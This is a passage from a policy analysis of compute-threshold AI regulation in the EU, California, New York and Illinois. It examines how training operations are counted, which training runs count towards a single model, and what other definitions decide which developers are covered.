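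It is also unclear how a developer could challenge a decision. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, though it doesn't remove developers' rights under other laws. In a separate dispute, Anthropic went to court after the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked a designation on constitutional and procedural grounds, while an appeals court upheld another. So American courts can review at least some decisions of this kind, but a developer disputing a classified benchmark result might not be able to see the test.

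The government can let companies know whether they face a review without publishing how it will assess them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export-control rules have used public thresholds for decades, such as encryption key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She suggests something similar for AI. Developers would use a public screen based on compute or capability to find out whether they face a review, but the tests used in the review would be secret. If the screen used compute, developers would need to know how to count their operations and how accurate the count had to be.

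## How exact is a count of training operations?

Every model seems to have an exact number of training operations behind it, even if nobody knows that number, because a chip either performs a multiplication or it doesn't. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make compute attractive to regulators, one of which is that it can be quantified.

Even Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds partly because compute is easy to measure, acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure it. Two developers could report different totals for the same run because one estimated it poorly or because they counted different things. Better records would help with poor estimates but would not resolve a disagreement about what to count.

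### What better instruments can't fix

People who study measurement call the disagreement about what to count "definitional uncertainty". The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (OIML, 2012, entry 2.27), a standard reference from the international committee JCGM, traces this uncertainty to "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand". A measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure. The uncertainty of a result can't in practice fall below the uncertainty in the definition, however good the instrument is.

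The length of the old metre bar, for example, varied with temperature, so it had no single value until the definition specified a temperature. A finer ruler would only have made this variation clearer.

A numerical threshold for training compute removes vagueness only if the law also defines which operations count. Even if a company had a perfect log of every operation on every chip it owns, including what each one was for, two engineers could agree on every line and still disagree about whether a model took more than 10^26 operations, because one of them includes the runs that failed. More facts wouldn't settle their disagreement, just as they wouldn't settle whether a borderline case counts as bald.

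### Estimating from the model

Developers can estimate compute from the model or from the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both methods. For some large language models, the estimate from the model is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A token is a piece of text, such as a short word or part of a longer one.

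The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass, which makes a prediction, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much arithmetic, adding four more operations.

D includes repeated tokens. One of the models in the Commission's examples made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, so its D is about 10 trillion.

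Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good test case because Meta published the inputs for both methods. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's paper gives the same total, as does the Austrian regulator RTR, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Llama's total is therefore nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one.

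The formula leaves out some of the computation a model does to relate the tokens in a passage to one another, and this computation grows with the length of the passage. In a footnote, the Commission treats it as negligible when a model has significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. A model with a billion parameters would meet this condition unless it read roughly 12 billion tokens at once, so almost every model meets it.

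For the formula, the Commission cites a paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins, but that paper compares passage length with the model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. The Commission seems to have substituted one quantity for the other. Llama passes the paper's test comfortably, since its width is 16,384 and most of its training used passages of about 8,000 tokens.

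The factor of 6 also depends on what counts as one operation. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single step. If we counted that step as one operation, the formula would become 3 × P × D and Llama's total would drop to 1.9 × 10^25. Engineers normally count it as two, and so do chip makers when they rate their products.

The EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. An assignment stores a value, and neither standard method counts assignments. A literal reading of the Act would therefore give a higher total than the Commission's own formula, though nobody seems to want developers to count assignments.

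### Estimating from the chips

The other formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak number of operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reached. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

Meta reported that training Llama took about 30.8 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. This figure is the number of chips multiplied by the training time in hours (N × L). The Commission uses 989 trillion operations per second as the H100's peak, and Meta put utilisation at 38–43%.

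| Method | Assumption | Llama 3.1 405B (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Chips | 38% utilisation | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Chips | 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Chips | 43% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| Chips | 100% utilisation | 1.1 × 10^26 |

Calculating the count as if the chips always ran at peak speed would put Llama above California's threshold. They performed fewer than half that many operations, because they spent the rest of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other, or recovering from faults.

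At 40% utilisation, the chip method gives a total about 16% higher than the model method. Part of the gap probably comes from lost time. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch of training, though its chips did useful work more than 90% of the time. The chip method's total may still include the lost hours, because the utilisation figures describe training while it was running normally.

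A gap of 16% is small, and it helps that Meta published its utilisation. Most developers of leading models don't, so outsiders have to guess it. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. In one, an image model trains for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, each with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second, for a total of about 1.1 × 10^23 operations. That is just above 10^23, the level at which the Commission normally presumes that a model able to generate language, images or video is general-purpose. If the true utilisation were 45%, the total would be below that level.

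A language model that the Commission calls Model H shows how badly the assumption can go wrong. It has a billion parameters and trained for 370,000 hours on H100s, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 operations at 50% utilisation. Those details match Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta says has 1.23 billion parameters and trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. If Model H is Llama 3.2 1B, the model method gives about 6.6 × 10^22, which is a tenth as much and below the 10^23 line. Either the chips were far less busy than the Commission assumed or the hours include work that the model formula leaves out.

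The peak rate can also be misleading. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists nearly 2,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that rate applies only when the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training doesn't work that way. A developer who multiplied the listed rate by 40% would report twice the real total.

All of these are mistakes or gaps in knowledge that Meta could resolve from its records. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commission's research centre, suggests comparing the two methods to check what developers declare. A tenfold gap like the one for Model H would be a good reason to ask for the records.

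### Which operations to include

The Commission gives "training compute" two meanings. For the 10^23 threshold, a developer counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer counts "cumulative" compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A model could take 8 × 10^22 operations to train directly and another 4 × 10^22 to produce its training data, and still fall below the lower threshold, even though its cumulative compute is 1.2 × 10^23.

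California's SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its total but is much less detailed. How much this matters depends on how the developer trained the model.

Developers can save time and memory by using numbers with fewer bits. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. American export rules for AI chips instead multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. If a training threshold worked the same way, moving an entire run from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would halve its total.

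California counts both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU's definition mentions only floating-point numbers. Heim and Koessler treat the two kinds of operation alike because training mostly uses floating-point arithmetic today but might not in future. A model trained entirely with integers could be well over California's threshold but have a total of zero under a literal reading of the EU's definition. The Commission would probably object to that reading, and could still designate the model based on its capabilities.

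A model's forward pass produces intermediate results that are needed again in the backward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, an increase of one third. This would raise a run of 8 × 10^25 operations to about 1.07 × 10^26.

The Commission excludes recomputation, which is sensible because it saves memory without making the model more capable. But the chips do perform those operations, and California's statute does not specify whether they count. The chip method has the same problem, since some companies include recomputation in reported utilisation and others don't.

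A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token, while a sparse model uses only some of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using 37 billion as the parameter count gives about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, while using 671 billion gives about 6 × 10^25, or 18 times as many.

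The lower figure is right because the model doesn't perform the other operations. There is little room for disagreement about this, but it is easy to use the higher figure by mistake. The Commission says that P is the total number of parameters, and a reader who missed the word "dense" in the same paragraph would place V3 far above the European threshold instead of well below it.

**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. Under the Commission's rule, the cumulative total includes the operations used to generate that text, including any the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the operations used to generate all 100.

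Suppose a developer generates training text with a model the same size as the one being trained, and keeps one token in ten. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so each token kept takes about 20 operations per parameter to produce. Training on it takes about six. If a tenth of the training tokens were generated this way, producing them would add about a third to the total.

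The guidelines make an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other text on the internet. The same data can therefore add to one developer's total and not to another's. A developer might lower its total by publishing its data, though the guidelines do not say whether it would have to do so before training began.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. If the developer trains once on every attempt (often called a rollout), generating them accounts for about a quarter of the arithmetic. That share can be much larger if the developer discards most rollouts without training on them.

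The Commission's annex on counting doesn't mention rollouts by name, but the general rule for cumulative compute seems to include them, because they clearly contribute to the model's capabilities and are a kind of private synthetic data. It is less clear whether to count the operations used to score them, which developers often do with a separate "reward model". The Commission excludes the operations used to train the reward model but doesn't mention those used to run it.

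In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training, the model's initial training on a huge amount of data. Fine-tuning afterwards usually took about 1% as much compute, and the highest share they knew of was 14%, apart from a small robotics model. They thought leaving it out would make little difference and would spare developers from measuring again each time they adjusted a model. They also noted that such adjustments could match the improvement from 5 to 20 times more training compute. A count of operations therefore misses most of that improvement, whether or not it includes fine-tuning.

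The argument that later training is too small to matter has become much weaker. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. For a model like that, counting only pre-training could leave out about half the total. The 2025 report that Heim worked on with Erben and Negele recommends counting, by default, all compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. The report says its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. It also notes that DeepSeek was the only major developer of reasoning models to share detailed information about how it trained them, which makes it hard to say how much reinforcement learning adds in general.

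Before a large training run, a developer tries out many ideas on smaller runs. The Commission excludes these experiments from the count if they improve the final model only through "lessons learnt by humans". It also excludes failed attempts to produce synthetic data, and tests that check a model without improving it.

Leaving out experiments could be the largest exclusion. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. Including experiments could more than double a model's total, and the company would need a way to divide them among its models. Most people would not call this work training the model. It is harder to decide what to count when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. The steps since the last save contributed nothing to the finished model,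 but they are still included in the chip-hours.

### How wide is the uncertain band?

Suppose a company's log shows the following work on one model.

| Work | Operations | Pre-training only | Commission's cumulative rule | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | 2 × 10^25 | | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | | Counts | Counts |
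| Recomputed steps | 2 × 10^25 | | | Counts |
| Exploratory runs | 10 × 10^25 | | | Counts |
| **Total** | | **7 × 10^25** | **1.1 × 10^26** | **2.3 × 10^26** |

I made up these figures to show the effect of the rules, but none of them is unusual for the practices described above.

The total varies by a factor of more than three depending on the counting rule, even though the company has a perfect record of what its chips did. If California's threshold applied, the model would exceed it under two of the three rules.

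A smaller uncertainty remains even when everyone follows the same rule. The Commission lets developers choose their own method, but they must document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. It allows this margin partly because a developer may have to estimate the total before training finishes.

For a model that took exactly 10^25 operations, an honest report could therefore be anywhere from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. Two careful developers could report figures on opposite sides of the European threshold whenever the true total is between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10^25. For California's threshold, that range would be 7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26.

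Heim and Koessler think the exact method of measurement is not critical, because the compute used for the largest runs has been growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 30% error equals about ten weeks of growth. This is a good argument if the aim is to find the few largest models, which will soon be far above any fixed threshold, but it is less reassuring for a developer whose model is close to the threshold. There may be many such models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold within months.

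Better instruments could narrow the 30%. Regulators depend on figures that developers report, and Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, and the H100 has counters that track its operations. But NVIDIA designed the counters for finding faults, and someone with access to the chip's basic software could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

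Even a secure meter would count a chip's operations without showing whether they were part of pre-training, a recomputed step or a failed experiment. Sorting them would still require a rule.

A convention can supply that rule, as conventions do in other areas of law. The value of a bank's assets, for example, also depends on how accountants count them. The Federal Reserve therefore specifies a reporting form and averages the totals over four quarters, so a bank near the $250 billion line can work out which side it is on. A compute law could likewise name one method, list what to include and make the resulting figure decisive. That would remove nearly all of the gap between the columns in the table and much of the 30%.

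The European Commission's guidelines only partly settle what to count. They are not binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission says that it can't provide a complete list of what to count because training methods change too quickly, and that its list of exclusions may change. In 2026 its page for the guidelines still offered the July 2025 text.

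The exclusion for "lessons learnt by humans" made sense when people ran the experiments, but it is unclear whether it applies if an AI agent runs them, draws the lessons and changes the training method itself. If the Commission added a rule for this case, a model's official total might change even though its training had not. JCGM notes that any change in the detail of a definition leads to a different definitional uncertainty, so a new rule can settle one question and raise another. A convention can make the count exact for current training methods, but it will need revising when developers find new ones.

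## Which training runs count towards one model?

Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then makes separate versions for programming, law and medicine, using another 3 × 10^25 operations on each. Even with perfect records and an agreed way to count operations, it isn't clear whether the company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, because the answer depends on which training runs are added together.

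| What the sum includes | Operations |
|---|---|
| One version's extra training | 3 × 10^25 |
| The base model | 8 × 10^25 |
| The base model and one version's extra training | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| The base model and all three versions' extra training | 1.7 × 10^26 |

The arithmetic is right in every row. The rows differ because the total depends on what counts as one model, and people can disagree about whether the company has one, three or four.

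### One thing or two?

The German logician Gottlob Frege discussed this kind of problem in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). If someone hands us a pile of playing cards and asks for its number, we can't answer until we know whether to count cards or packs.

Frege argues in §62 of *The Foundations of Arithmetic* that if a sign is to stand for an object, we need "a criterion for deciding in all cases whether b is the same as a". Philosophers call this an identity criterion. Frege's best-known example is the direction of a line. Two lines have the same direction exactly when they are parallel, and someone who knows this can count the directions in a drawing of ten lines.

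Frege added that we may not always be able to apply the criterion. For example, a company might hide which base model it started from. Outsiders would then lack information they need to apply the criterion, but the criterion itself would be no less clear.

Quine summed up the demand in the slogan "no entity without identity". In *On What There Is* (1948), he imagines someone who believes in merely possible people, and asks whether the possible fat man in an empty doorway and the possible bald man there are one possible man or two. Nobody has a way to decide. He takes this as a reason not to talk about possible men, but lawmakers can't as easily stop talking about models.

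If A is the same model as B, then B is the same model as A, and if B is also the same model as C, then A is the same model as C. "Developed from" therefore can't define sameness, because the programming version was developed from the base, not the other way around. "Only slightly different from" can't either, because many slight differences can add up to a large one.

This casts doubt on the idea that each version is the base model at a later stage. If the programming and medical versions are both the same model as the base, they must be the same model as each other, even though they have different parameters and skills.

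### The ship of Theseus

According to Plutarch, the Athenians preserved Theseus's ship by replacing its planks as they rotted, and philosophers argued about whether it was still the same ship. Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder in 1655 by imagining that someone kept the old planks and reassembled them. There would then be two ships, one with an unbroken history and one with the original wood, and they can't both be the ship Theseus sailed.

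Each training step can adjust nearly every parameter, so a finished model may share almost no parameter values with the model at the start of the run. Developers still call it one model because each version was made by updating the previous one.

That reasoning works for a single line of development but gives no single answer when the line splits. In Hobbes's version of the Ship of Theseus, there is a second ship only because someone keeps the old planks and reassembles them. In AI, splitting is routine because anyone with a model's parameters can copy the file and train the copies differently.

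### Where a run or a model ends

Engineers have a convention for counting operations, but there is no equally settled one for "training run" or "model".

Developers regularly save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training. If a company stops a run in March to use the chips elsewhere, then resumes from a checkpoint in June with new data, it could describe the same computation as one run or two.

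Checkpoints make models hard to count in the same way. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a suite of 16 language models with 154 checkpoints each. Pythia can be counted as one suite, 16 models or 2,464 sets of parameters, much as Frege's pile can be counted as one pack or 52 cards.

A strict criterion would treat two models as the same exactly when they have the same structure and parameters. This is precise, but it would mean that every training step produces a new model. It also conflicts with how people treat quantisation, which rounds the parameters so that a model takes up less memory. Quantisation can change almost every stored number, yet most users would say they were running a compressed copy of the same model. A looser criterion based on similar behaviour would avoid this conflict, but someone would have to decide how similar the behaviour must be.

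Merging creates a model with two immediate parents. If the company averages the parameters of its programming and medical versions, adding the parents' totals gives 2.2 × 10^26 operations, but this counts the base model's training twice. Counting each operation once gives 1.4 × 10^26.

A shared name is also a poor guide to which training runs count together. Meta pre-trained the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models in its Llama 3.1 family separately. By contrast, it made the later Llama 3.2 1B by cutting down the 8-billion-parameter model and training what was left, using the outputs of the two smaller Llama 3.1 models as a guide. By the standard formula, that training took about 6.6 × 10^22 operations, and pre-training the 8-billion-parameter model took about 7 × 10^23. Counting both would multiply the small model's total by about twelve and put it above the European Commission's 10^23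 threshold for general-purpose models.

### Adding later training in California

Under *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), a model's compute total includes its original training run plus any reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or other "material modifications" that the developer later makes to an earlier foundation model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also treats the threshold as cumulative. Each of the three versions therefore totals 1.1 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model, though the base model is not.

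The wording is less clear about whether the versions count towards each other. Suppose each took only 10^25 extra operations. The base and one version would then total 9 × 10^25, while the whole family would total 1.1 × 10^26. Counting only the base and the one version seems the better reading, because the definition is about what a particular model "was trained using", and the medical training did not help produce the programming version. But someone could read "any subsequent fine-tuning" as including all three versions, since the developer applied all of it to the same preceding model.

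A more serious gap appears when a different company does the later training. An outside company that takes the 8 × 10^25 base and adds 3 × 10^25 operations seems to produce a frontier model. But SB 53 puts duties on a "frontier developer", a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification, and the outside company itself used less than a third of the required amount.

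The specification could be read to include the original run, so that its compute counts towards the outside company's total. This reading would fit the law's purpose, but a company facing a penalty could reasonably argue that it never "used" the first 8 × 10^25 operations. If a court agreed, the frontier model would have no frontier developer, because the base model's developer never trained anything above the threshold.

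New York copied this wording when it amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) in March 2026. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that Illinois's definition also matches California's, so the gap could matter in three states.

### The European rules

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used to train a model. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards this total if they are meant to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment".

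The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends, so it interprets "model" broadly. A model begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) does to it afterwards counts as part of the same model, even after release. The provider has to keep track of the total training compute throughout, and notify the Commission if it reaches 10^25 floating-point operations.

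The base model in the main example already used eight times as much compute as that threshold, so later training doesn't change its status. But suppose every compute figure in the example were a tenth as large, and the company released the base model before making the three versions. Under the recital, counting would seem to stop at release, with the base model at 8 × 10^24. Under the guidelines, counting continues after release, and the first version brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

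The broad approach is hard to apply when a base model is developed into several versions. If all three versions count as one model, its total should perhaps include all their training. With a base of 8 × 10^24 and three additions of 10^24, the family would then exceed the European threshold, even though each version's own total is only 9 × 10^24. The Commission's general test of whether compute contributed to the model's capabilities doesn't resolve this, since the answer depends on whether "the model" means one version or the family.

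Llama 3.2 1B is hard to classify for another reason. Meta started with part of an older model but then trained it on trillions of tokens, which looks like a large pre-training run of its own.

A different rule applies when someone other than the provider modifies a model. Under recital 97 of the Act, modifying a model can produce a new one, and the European Commission considers whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances.

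A third of 8 × 10^25 is about 2.7 × 10^25, so an outside company that added 3 × 10^25 would exceed the threshold and become a provider. Because the base model counts as a model with systemic risk, the modified model would too, and the company would have to notify the Commission. The Commission counts only compute that directly updates parameters towards this threshold, so if a little over a tenth of the 3 × 10^25 were used to generate training data, the company's total would fall below it.

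The Commission chose a fraction of the original compute because training on a given amount of data takes more operations when the model is larger. A fixed threshold would cover small changes to big models but leave out big changes to small ones. Using a third of the original compute means training on roughly a third as much data as the original training used.

If an outside company can't be expected to know or estimate how much compute the original model took, and the original has systemic risk, the company's limit is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, instead of a third of the original's compute. Two companies could each use 5 × 10^24 operations to make the same change to the 8 × 10^25 base, and their models could be identical. The company that knew the base's total would be well below its limit of 2.7 × 10^25, while the one that didn't would be above its limit.

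When a company modifies a model repeatedly, the guidelines don't specify whether "the original model" means the first base model or the latest version. Suppose an outside company adds 2 × 10^25 operations to the base model, then another 2 × 10^25 to the result, and so on. After five rounds it has added 10^26, more than the base model took to train. If "the original model" means the latest version, no round uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it means the first base model and the additions accumulate, the company exceeds the one-third threshold in the second round. Even under the first reading, the Commission could find that the overall change was significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative.

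### A separate line for fine-tuning

The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The bill, as quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, covered a model made by fine-tuning "a covered model" with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

Each addition in the example meets that figure exactly, but the clause doesn't cover any of the three versions because their base took 8 × 10^25 operations and so isn't a covered model. With a base of 1.2 × 10^26, the same additions would have produced three more covered models, if each cost enough. The bill's main clause applied to models "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. If that included fine-tuning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold, but it would then be hard to see why fine-tuning needed its own clause.

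The first version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2025) had a similar problem with the word "run". It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost over $100 million in compute, but it counted only the cost of "the final training run". At 40% utilisation and an illustrative price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip, the extra 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $42 million, or about $154 million with the base model's training included. A company could therefore have argued that its fine-tuning was the final run and that its model cost too little to be covered.

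Here is how the main example comes out under each set of rules.

| Rule | The same company adds 3 × 10^25 | An outside company adds 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and New York's law since March 2026 | Frontier model, at 1.1 × 10^26 | Probably a frontier model, but it is unclear who has the duties |
| EU guidelines | Same model as the base, already above 10^25 | The outside company becomes a provider |
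| SB 1047, final version | Fine-tuning clause does not apply | Fine-tuning clause does not apply |
| New York's December 2025 version | Depends on which run is final | Depends on which run is final |

### Models trained on other models' outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". This can pass on the teacher's abilities without copying any of its parameters.

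A model can build on two others in different ways. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that it had trained on answers from its own model R1. This version started with the parameters of Meta's model and got much of its new skill from R1. By the standard formula, pre-training the Llama model took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and pre-training DeepSeek's V3, on which R1 is based, took about 3.3 × 10^24. Counting both in full gives nearly 10^25, the European threshold, although DeepSeek's own training of the combined model took only a tiny fraction of that.

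New York's December 2025 version had a clause covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Suppose a company used 5 × 10^24 operations to train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model that had taken 1.2 × 10^26. At the same illustrative price, training the student would cost about $7 million, so the clause could apply even though the student's training compute was far below 10^26 operations.

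The clause covered a student model only if it was smaller than its teacher and had "similar or equivalent capabilities", which still required a judgement about similarity. The teacher also had to qualify through its own compute and cost, so a student of a student was outside the category, however much ability it had inherited.

New York's amendment removed the clause and the $100 million cost requirement, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

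Maldonado argues that distillation and quantisation can produce smaller models that keep much of a larger model's behaviour at a fraction of its cost, so models with the same capabilities can face different rules. This is a good argument for having some rule about distilled models, but a weaker one for New York's clause, because a company distilling a rival's model may not know whether training that model took more than 10^26 operations or cost $100 million.

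The remaining rules only partly cover a student model trained on data generated by a teacher model. SB 53 counts later changes to "a preceding foundation model", which fits training that starts from existing parameters much better than training a student from random ones. The AI Act's cumulative total can include the compute used to generate the student's training data. But generating the data takes much less compute than training the teacher, and neither the recital nor the Commission's general rule makes clear whether the teacher's own training counts. The Commission can still designate a capable student directly.

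### What the law needs

The Commission's rule for a provider's own work comes closest of these to an identity criterion in Frege's sense. Two versions are the same model if they share a large pre-training run, much as two lines have the same direction if they are parallel. The rule works as long as each version has only one such run.

The rule is different for outside companies. If the provider and an outside company gave the base model the same extra training, they could end up with identical parameters. Yet the provider's result would count as a later stage of the old model, while the outside company's could count as a new one. This distinction makes little sense as an account of what a model is. It is easier to defend as a way of deciding who must assess the risks, because the original provider can't foresee everything others will do to its model.

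SB 53 specifies which earlier operations a developer must include in a model's compute total, but not whether the result is a new model. This rarely matters for reporting, because a developer must publish a report for either a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The developer still has to decide which modifications are substantial. The largest developers must explain in a public document how they decide this, so the state has left part of the question to them.

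Rules of this kind often work well enough in law. For years Britain's vehicle licensing agency gave a radically altered car points for the parts it kept, with five for the chassis and one for the engine. A car needed at least eight of the fourteen points to keep its registration number. The agency could apply this rule without deciding whether a car with seven points was a different car in some deeper sense. It needed an answer for its records, and owners needed to be able to work it out.

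A compute law could meet the same standard without a theory of what a model is. It could count every operation in the history of a particular set of parameters once, whoever performed it. It would then have to specify who has the duties when several companies did the work. This method would give 1.1 × 10^26 operations for each of the three versions and 1.4 × 10^26 for the merged model, and it would close the gap for outside modifiers in California.

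Regulators would still need to decide separately how to treat distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. If they counted the full training compute of every model whose text a student learned from, most new language models' totals would include the compute of dozens of others, because the public internet is full of chatbot answers. Counting none of it would let a company train a very capable student and report a small total. The choice of a rule between these extremes depends on how much of a teacher's ability a student has to acquire before regulators should worry, which can't be determined from a record of the operations.

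## What else in the laws decides who is covered?

A company's duties under these laws depend on more than the amount of compute used in training. In California, the model must also be a "foundation model", and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong in the strictest category, but the developer can contest this.

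### The words before the number

SB 53 has applied in California since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J. B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect the same day.

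All three laws define a foundation model in the same words, as an AI model "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" (AGORA's copy of SB 53; New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). A model has to meet every condition, and none of them contains a number.

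"Broad" and "wide range" are relative terms, just as "large" is. In 2018 Google trained its language model BERT on English Wikipedia and several thousand books. That was a broad data set for its time, but it is narrow compared with the large parts of the public internet that developers use now. Coverage also depends on how much work counts as adapting a model, since an engineer with enough data and time can retrain almost any model to do something new.

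"Designed for generality of output" is vague too, but whether a model meets it depends less on the year. If a company set out to build a general writing assistant in 2020, that will still be true in 2040.

This hardly matters for the big chatbots, because they easily meet all the conditions. A harder case would be a model trained on protein and DNA sequences with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its data might come from every branch of life but contain only biological sequences. Its outputs would also all be sequences, though scientists could use them to design enzymes, study inherited diseases or develop vaccines. Two lawyers could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the data set was broad.

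If the model isn't a foundation model, its developer has no duties under any of the three laws, however far its training compute is above the threshold. That would be odd, because the first danger listed in each law's definition of "catastrophic risk" is expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The compute threshold still settles most cases. A model trained with 10^24 operations is outside all three laws however "broad" is interpreted, and so is nearly every other existing model. Whether a model is a foundation model matters only if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

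### Small differences between the states

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely tracking the definitions in the California and New York laws. One of a few differences is that California and New York define "artificial intelligence model", while Illinois leaves that term undefined and borrows a definition of "artificial intelligence" from its Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act.

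Because the California and New York laws include the words "intends to use", a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run. Its status would be less clear if it planned to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations but stopped at 9 × 10^25. The laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and the company would never have made one.

Illinois's definition omits the words about what the person has used or intends to use. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This makes it somewhat easier to include the computing power from a base model's original training in the total for an outside company that modifies the model.

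On the Illinois General Assembly's website, the threshold appears as "1026 integer or floating-point operations", apparently because the page lost the superscript in 10^26. Read literally, that would cover every foundation model. A court is unlikely to read it that way, because the rest of the Act would then make no sense.

### Which developers are "large"?

All three states reserve their heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", which is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it.

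In California, every frontier developer must produce the release and incident reports described earlier. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. New York's penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that ignored its duties.

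The legislatures defined "large" exactly, as revenue above $500 million. An accountant can check that, although people could disagree about who controls a company, for instance when one investor holds 45% of the shares and half the board seats.

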